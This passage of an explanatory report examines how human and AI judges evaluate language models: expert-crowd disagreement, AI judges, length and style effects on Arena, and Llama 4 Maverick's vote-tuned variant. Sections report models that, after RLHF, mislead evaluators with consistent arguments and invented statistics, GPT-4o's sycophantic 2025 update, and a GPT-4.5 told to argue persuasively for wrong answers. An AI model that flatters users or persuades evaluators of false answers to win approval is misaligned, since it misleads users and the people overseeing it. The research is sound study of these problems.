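3. MultiPref's models span about 20 points from first to last. Six evenly spaced models would be 4.0 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 6.4% chance of swapping. Ten models in the same span would be 2.2 points apart, with about a 20% chance per pair.
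4. Six models have five neighbouring pairs, so the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.936⁵, or 0.28. Ten models have nine pairs, so the chance is 1 − 0.801⁹, or 0.86.

For 20 models, the figure rises to 0.9997. Adding models to a fixed span creates more neighbouring pairs and brings the models in each pair closer together.

The calculation assumes that the shifts are normally distributed and independent across models, and that they would be the same size in a larger ranking. Six models provide very little data for estimating any of this. Models with a similar style would probably shift together, which would make swaps between them less likely. The calculation also assumes that models are evenly spaced, but Jha notes that real leaderboards cluster them more tightly, which would make swaps more likely.

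Jha also resampled the actual MultiPref comparisons, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples. This matches the calculated figure for six models, but only by coincidence. The calculation assumes evenly spaced models, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping by itself, and applying the same formula to all five gaps gives about 62% instead of 28%. The resampling also reuses the same judges' labels, so it measures the effect of choosing different prompts more than the effect of hiring different people. The 0.86 for ten models is therefore best read as a rough illustration.

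The direction of the argument is better supported than its numbers. Arena's top ten text models in September 2026 were so close that the first would beat the tenth only about 52% of the time. If experts' and voters' win rates differed as much as experts' and crowdworkers' did on MultiPref, the order within that top ten would depend heavily on who voted. But a ranking can still be useful with a model out of place. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.96, and would hardly matter to someone choosing between the first model and the ninth.

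### What to do with split pairs

Using all 10,461 comparisons requires a rule for items on which two judges in the same group disagree. For the full ranking, Jha counted an item as a win for answer A if either judge chose A, otherwise as a win for B if either chose B, and as a tie only if both judges called a tie. Other rules change that order of priority or count every disagreement as a tie.

| Rule for split pairs | Group labels differ | Groups name opposite winners | Models that change place |
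|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count them as ties | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The same judgments produce a share of reversed winners anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for handling split votes. A reversal rate therefore means little unless the analyst states that rule. Jha describes 9.2% as a floor because unanimous items tend to be easier, but counting splits as ties gives a lower figure because it removes many of the conflicts.

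One rule, which favours A over a tie and a tie over B, changes the ranks of four of the six models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which B wins 1.78 times as often as A, and points out that the reverse rule leaves the ranking unchanged. Few analysts would choose the first rule, but this arbitrary decision about how to process the labels changed the ranking more than replacing crowdworkers with experts did.

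### SummEval, where each group agrees with itself

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) uses scores instead of pairwise preferences. It covers 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had written papers on automatic summarisation, and both groups received the same instructions. The correlation between the crowdworkers' average scores and the experts' was close to zero.

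Readers can tell what is wrong with a summary from the experts' scores, but barely from the crowdworkers' scores. Three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show this. The experts gave a clear, accurate summary 5.0 on every criterion, while the crowdworkers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary contained the error "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 3.4. The third got the facts right but repeated itself ("caught on camera camera camera"). The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

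Narayanan's reanalysis largely rules out random scoring by the crowdworkers as the reason they disagree with the experts. A single crowdworker's scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and on relevance the crowdworkers agree with one another slightly more than the experts do. But the crowd's average correlates with the experts' average at only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the criterion.

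Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in the scores depends on which system wrote the summary. The share is 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1%, the level expected by chance, for the crowdworkers. The source article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers apparently responded to something shared by all the summaries of an article, perhaps the story itself, and hardly at all to differences between systems.

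The crowd's scores are consistent enough to pass a standard reliability check, but they are not valid for ranking summarisation systems because they contain almost no information about those systems. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares how individual SummEval judges ranked systems for relevance, and finds much closer agreement among the experts than among the crowdworkers. MultiPref has the opposite pattern, with frequent disagreement about single answers but identical rankings of models. Agreement on items and agreement on rankings can each occur without the other, so an evaluator has to measure whichever one the decision depends on.

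Expertise may not be the whole reason for the gap on SummEval, because the procedure differed too. The crowdworkers scored once, without seeing anyone else's scores. In a second round, the experts reviewed any of their scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and they could see the colleague's score. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41, which was below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71. Such a review can correct oversights, but it can also pull people towards a shared opinion, so the rise does not prove that the final scores are more accurate.

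The second round probably cannot explain the near-zero correlation, since it targeted only large disagreements. Narayanan also tested whether the crowdworkers had given each summary one overall impression instead of four separate scores. To some extent they had, but their overall scores hardly correlated with the experts' overall scores either (0.07). The crowdworkers also did not simply reward length. A mistake in matching their scores to the summaries would produce a similar pattern, and statistics on agreement among the crowdworkers could not reveal it. Narayanan does not settle on a cause and warns against treating the result as proof that crowdworkers do poor work.

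### When the averages point in opposite directions

The groups' differences nearly cancelled out on MultiPref, but not in a study of literary writing, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). In that study, 28 readers trained in creative-writing master's programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by human writers with passages by AI models. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing for its quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI writing.

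The general readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of single passages (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers), but on average they had a clear preference.

The gap also depended on the models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which also compares expert and lay readers, reports a difference of 38.7 percentage points between the groups on writing quality when the models worked from prompts. After the models were trained further on the work of particular authors, both groups preferred the AI writing and the difference fell to 6.7 points. The experts' judgments changed much more than the lay readers' did, possibly because the further training removed clichés and awkward phrases that only the experts had objected to. A check against experts can therefore become outdated when the models change.

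### Which humans an AI judge agrees with

Developers often validate an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with humans. To test what affects that rate, Jha had three openly available models, two Qwen models from Alibaba and one Gemma model from Google, judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority choice than with the experts' majority choice.

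| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures cover only comparisons on which the AI judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. With all comparisons included, the crowd's advantage shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges the confidence interval reached zero. All three models leaned towards the crowd, but only weakly. Changing the output format had a much larger effect. When one judge had to reply with a bare digit instead of a short structured record, it repeated its own verdict on only 47% of items. Jha suggests that the lean towards the crowd could come from training, since developers often collect preference data from paid crowdworkers, but did not test this.

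The earlier study *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found a similar tendency on specialist questions. An AI judge agreed with lay users on 80% of comparisons in both dietetics and mental health, and less often with specialists in those fields. Instructing the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists and lowered its agreement with the lay users to 76%.

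On SummEval, the AI judge agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes score the summaries, and the largest model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The smallest model's correlation with the experts was only 0.13, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at or below 0.05 across model sizes. An AI judge therefore doesn't always agree more with the same group, and a developer could truthfully report either a strong or a negligible correlation with human scores for the same outputs.

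The best-known claim of this kind comes from MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time with ties excluded, while the judges agreed with one another 81% of the time. As they explain, the comparison favours GPT-4 because any judge that reliably picks the majority's answer will seem to agree with people more than people agree with one another. For example, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people.

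Whenever a human judge's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website displayed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. The judges said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If the published votes include those changes, they raise the reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans. That figure also covers only questions where neither side called a tie, and most of the judges were graduate students.

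## Errors that evaluators miss in confident or persuasive answers

If confident wording makes errors harder to notice, a model that always writes confidently has an advantage on every question. The votes alone can't show whether GPT-4's explanations changed MT-Bench judges' minds by pointing out real mistakes or simply by being convincing. Other experiments have used answers whose errors the researchers already knew or had carefully looked for.

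### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first examined what an overall quality score contains. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were the reference texts that came with the datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error:

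- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims or offers that go beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as a changed figure in a summary
- self-contradiction

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Each kind of error gets a weight, which is the expected drop in the score when that error is present and the others stay the same. Their method, Lasso, sets a weight to zero when it adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten kinds of error had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the data can't show how much people mind them.

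The regression relies on the crowdworkers' own error marks, so a text whose errors they missed counts as error-free. Factual errors would therefore get a small weight whether people didn't care about them or cared but failed to notice them, so a small weight doesn't show that people care more about getting an answer than about its accuracy.

An attention check in the same study shows how an overall impression can affect marks for specific errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a text with the same model's answer to a different request. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make an answer's facts false. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then marked errors consistent with that judgment.

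### Assertive answers seem more accurate than they are

In the second part of the study, the researchers varied the tone of the answers by instructing the models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions made the language simpler or more complex. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions. To estimate how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves.

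| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers and researchers ranked the three styles in exactly opposite orders by the number of errors they found, with crowdworkers finding the fewest in the assertive answers and researchers the most. Crowdworkers also marked inconsistency in only 2.6% of the assertive answers, compared with 19.3% for the researchers. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

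The 300 checked answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 50 or 60 answers, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The evidence for the main finding is a little stronger. Crowdworkers' percentages were 22 points lower than the researchers' on assertive answers and 5 points lower on cautious ones, and a rough calculation puts the difference between these two gaps at just over two standard errors.

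Lack of time may explain part of the shortfall. The crowdworkers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence for each pair of answers. At the study's median pay of over £13 an hour, that implies less than three minutes to read two answers and check them for seven kinds of error.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also made some answers worse. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin, which deserves a low score. Separating the effects of tone and usefulness would require pairs of answers that contain the same facts and differ only in wording.

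The crowdworkers in this study gave absolute ratings, so the results apply only indirectly to pairwise preferences. In a comparison, a bias towards assertive answers cancels out if both answers are equally assertive, but favours a model that is habitually more assertive than the other. In the study, Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The researchers treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways.

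The study's experts were its own authors, who knew what they expected to find. Its models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the finding that evaluators rely on surface features is probably less dated. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can mask factual errors.

### Training a model to win approval

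If evaluators miss certain errors, training on their judgements could make those errors more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This training can raise scores by improving the answers or just by making them look better to evaluators.

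*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human verdicts on a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks with known solutions. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

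For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on human verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests before reaching a verdict.

The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers to reading comprehension questions, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The reading evaluators had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. The programming evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

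| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

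Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly improved, and with the Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted its wrong answers to these questions far more often after training. In the second row, they were wrong more than half the time.

Evaluators' error rates rose even though they put in no less effort. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people don't account for the increase.

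The evaluators' comments show some of what changed with training. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of invented statistics. The programs it wrote after training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the code. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the one written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator tried.

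As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true solutions as the reward. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, caused most of the problem.

### Disputes about the time limit and the training

Reading a 5,000-token passage at normal speed takes about 15 minutes. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could only search it for relevant lines, which makes a well-written argument with quotations unusually influential. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ with more or less capable evaluators, and they did not vary the time allowed. The three-minute limit is still realistic for many preference datasets, whose voters may take only about a minute per comparison and get no bonus for being right.

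Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more damaging objection, about how the models were trained, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code for the reading task and found that the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The language model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

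They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With the Arena-based reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so it may also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

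According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose, since human evaluators can't check long texts either. That is true of some evaluators, but the original paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage or that the language model saw little of it. Readers would assume that the language model could have learned to answer correctly but learned to persuade instead.

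The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever made those answers persuasive. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they retrained a model for only one of its three settings. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not test whether fixing this would change the result.

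They also accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several training changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable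 answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. A/B tests compare thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product. The results suggested that users liked the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also had people with long experience of designing model behaviour try the new version, and some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and the company released it despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

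*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on accounts from current and former employees. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault more precisely than OpenAI's account suggests.

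Many users complained after OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. People who complain in public are not a random sample, so the backlash doesn't prove that most users disliked the update. But people may enjoy one flattering answer and still tire of an assistant that keeps flattering them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Preference votes also miss these changes because they record only short-term reactions.

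OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures from the A/B test, so how much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain. Still, this is a rare case in which preferences and expert judgements about the same model conflicted before a release, and the company later concluded that it should have given the experts more weight.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let volunteers try some new versions early and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, but the commercial incentive remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and that some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The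 message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5%.

### How much agreement people want

Several experiments have since measured whether people prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated such answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when they imagined a situation and when they chatted with the AI themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

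This last result is relevant to any leaderboard that asks only which answer is better. If the question had been which assistant gave the most useful advice, the sycophantic one might have had no advantage.

However, people do not always want more agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers about personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived quality rose from critical to neutral or mildly affirming answers, then fell as flattery increased.

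*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar limit with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. The study compared four versions of the model that differed in their hidden instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the standard version had no special instructions. On a test of common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong or different answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

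About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the standard version. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the standard one. The standard version was already quite sycophantic, so these ratings may mean people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery.

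The accuracy figures come from the misconceptions test, not from the conversations that people rated. Those conversations were about matters with no correct answer, such as a four-day working week, or about the wording of an email. Participants therefore gave lower ratings to a manner that goes with being right more often on other questions, but they weren't choosing false statements over true ones. An AI grader also found that feedback from the objective version didn't lead to significantly better emails, so users had little practical reason to value it more on that task. Because each person used only one version, the study can't show how they would have voted in a direct comparison.

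### What helps evaluators notice errors

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can tell good advice from bad during a conversation. In their first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

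In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer to a question they had been unsure about. Students switched to the model's answer 79% of the time, slightly more often when that answer was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%), though the difference was well within chance. Among students who had just seen the model give wrong advice four times in a row, 61% still accepted its fifth answer.

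People became more careful when they learned the correct answers. Across the experiments with this feedback, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The conversations apparently gave people almost no clue to the assistant's accuracy. The truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success.

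The model was instructed to deceive, and the students were not allowed to look anything up, so ordinary users should do better than this. But someone voting on two chatbot answers is usually in the same position as the students who got no feedback. They ask about something they don't know, pick the answer that seems better, and never find out whether it was right.

Evaluators can miss errors even when they have tools and extra time. The programming evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code and used more than nine of their ten minutes, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. Their own tests were too few and too simple to expose the faults, which the benchmark's much larger set of tests caught. This suggests that a tool helps only if it checks things the evaluator wouldn't have thought of. Researchers have proposed several aids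 of this kind, including AI-written critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between two models. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Asking evaluators to look for errors before they give a verdict may also help. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't checked. Some of this effect could come from a wish to be consistent, because the same person marked the errors and gave the score. Checking also can't help with errors that people miss, and they found few of the errors in assertive answers.

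## Length and formatting in Arena votes

An answer's length and formatting are easier to measure than its accuracy, because a program can count words, headings and bold phrases. Since August 2024, Arena's researchers have used such counts to estimate how much these features affect a model's rating. Their method, style control, estimates how the models would rank if all answers had the same length and formatting. People disagree about whether longer answers win votes because voters like length itself or because those answers contain more information, though few dispute the calculations.

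### How style control works

In the summer of 2024 GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small and cheap model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the platform, traced part of this to style. The group counted four things in every answer: its tokens, headers, bold phrases and list items. It then added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

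log-odds that A beats B = strength_A − strength_B + β · (style difference)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Without the last term, this is the ordinary model behind the ratings. With four features there are four differences, and each has its own β. The difference in length is relative:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20 extra tokens more weight when the answers are short. The result is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The researchers then rescale each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the four βs comparable.

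The regression can estimate β because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If models of a given strength win more often when their answer is longer, β for length is positive. The program fits the strengths and the βs together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
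| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is by far the largest factor. Formatting seems to matter more when the regression omits length, because long answers usually have more lists and headings. Adding length reduces the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, while adding formatting leaves the coefficient for length nearly the same.

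### What length is worth in a win rate

Suppose one standard deviation of the relative difference is 0.25, the gap between an answer of 500 tokens and one of 300. This value is invented, but the calculation is the same for any other. If two equally strong models give equally formatted answers of these lengths, the model with the longer answer has log-odds of winning of 0.249, which is a win rate of 56.2% instead of 50%, or a lead of 43 rating points. Only 15 points separated the top ten text models in September 2026.

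If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and its answers are always longer by that amount, its log-odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of 53.9%. Length therefore accounts for about six percentage points of A's win rate and 43 of its 70 rating points, which leaves A ahead by 27. If A had won only 55% of the votes, the same subtraction would have put it behind B.

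### Models that rose and fell

The first adjusted rankings, from August 2024, changed as follows, with some models sharing a rank.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

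After the adjustment, the two small models fell furthest and the Claude models rose, as the Claude models' admirers had expected. That match is weak evidence that the new order is more accurate, because the expectation came from users' impressions.

Style control later became the default for Arena's text ranking. In a sample of votes from April to July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently and it wanted to study how. In May 2026 it applied the style-control technique to two other biases it had found in votes from battles that begin inside an ordinary chat. One new term corrects for an answer's position on the screen, and the other for the advantage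 a model has when its maker also produced the earlier turns of the conversation.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score that ranked second on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not from the version people could download. Users soon noticed that the experimental version wrote much longer answers, full of emoji. When Arena tested the released version a few days later, it came 32nd.

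Meta mentioned in the small print of its announcement that the tested version was optimised for conversation, and it defended such experiments as routine. Arena replied that Meta had read the rules in a way Arena did not expect from a model provider, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, and promised to change its policy.

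Under the April 2026 version of that policy, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Developers may still test unreleased variants privately, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises on other grounds.

The votes for the experimental version were genuine, and its rank fairly reflected what voters liked. The rank misled people who took it as a measure of the downloadable model, or of ability. The two versions ranked thirty places apart, which gives some idea of how much a developer can raise a model's rank by training for votes, although nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between them.

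Later that month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and tone. An AI model sorted answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. One very positive example answers a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk with more than 200 words and six emoji, and begins by calling the question "very specific and delightful". Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. When emoji and tone were added to the regression, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, and the more sober Claude 3.7 rose.

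Judging by the coefficients, cheerfulness was probably not the main cause of those wins. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for very positive tone and almost exactly zero for emoji. Chatty answers tend to be long, and the regression attributes most of their advantage to length. But a developer can train a model to please voters in ways that nobody has thought to measure, such as complimenting the user's question in neutral language, and style control would count the resulting votes toward the model's strength.

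### Padding or information

Adding a sentence on when to call a doctor makes an answer about a feverish child both longer and better. If voters prefer the answer because of that sentence, the data used in the regression show only that the longer answer won. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes the answer longer and may also make it better.

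The estimated length coefficient β averages the effects of useful sentences and filler. Style control then deducts the same amount for each unit of extra length, whether it is useful or filler. It therefore deducts too much from a model whose long answers are thorough. A model that pads its answers may lose too much or too little, depending on how voters react to padding. More votes would make β more precise but would not correct these errors.

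One possible test is whether adjusted rankings agree better with measures of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent tried this in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), using votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Compar:IA's public ranking also has style control. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

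For their own analysis, the researchers used about 127,000 French votes on 116 models. They compared the raw ranking with two adjusted ones and measured how well each matched the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Ranking of the French votes | Correlation with the index (38 models) |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.717 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.703 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.635 |

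Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with the index and with the six other benchmarks that had enough models in common, though every one of these differences was within the range of chance. If style were pure bias, the adjustment should have brought the ranking closer to the index, but the result doesn't show that raw rankings are better either. Models that format heavily also tend to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.60), so formatting may partly be a sign of a strong model, and adjusting for it would remove that information. The comparison can't settle whether the biggest moves were right, because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the 38 models.

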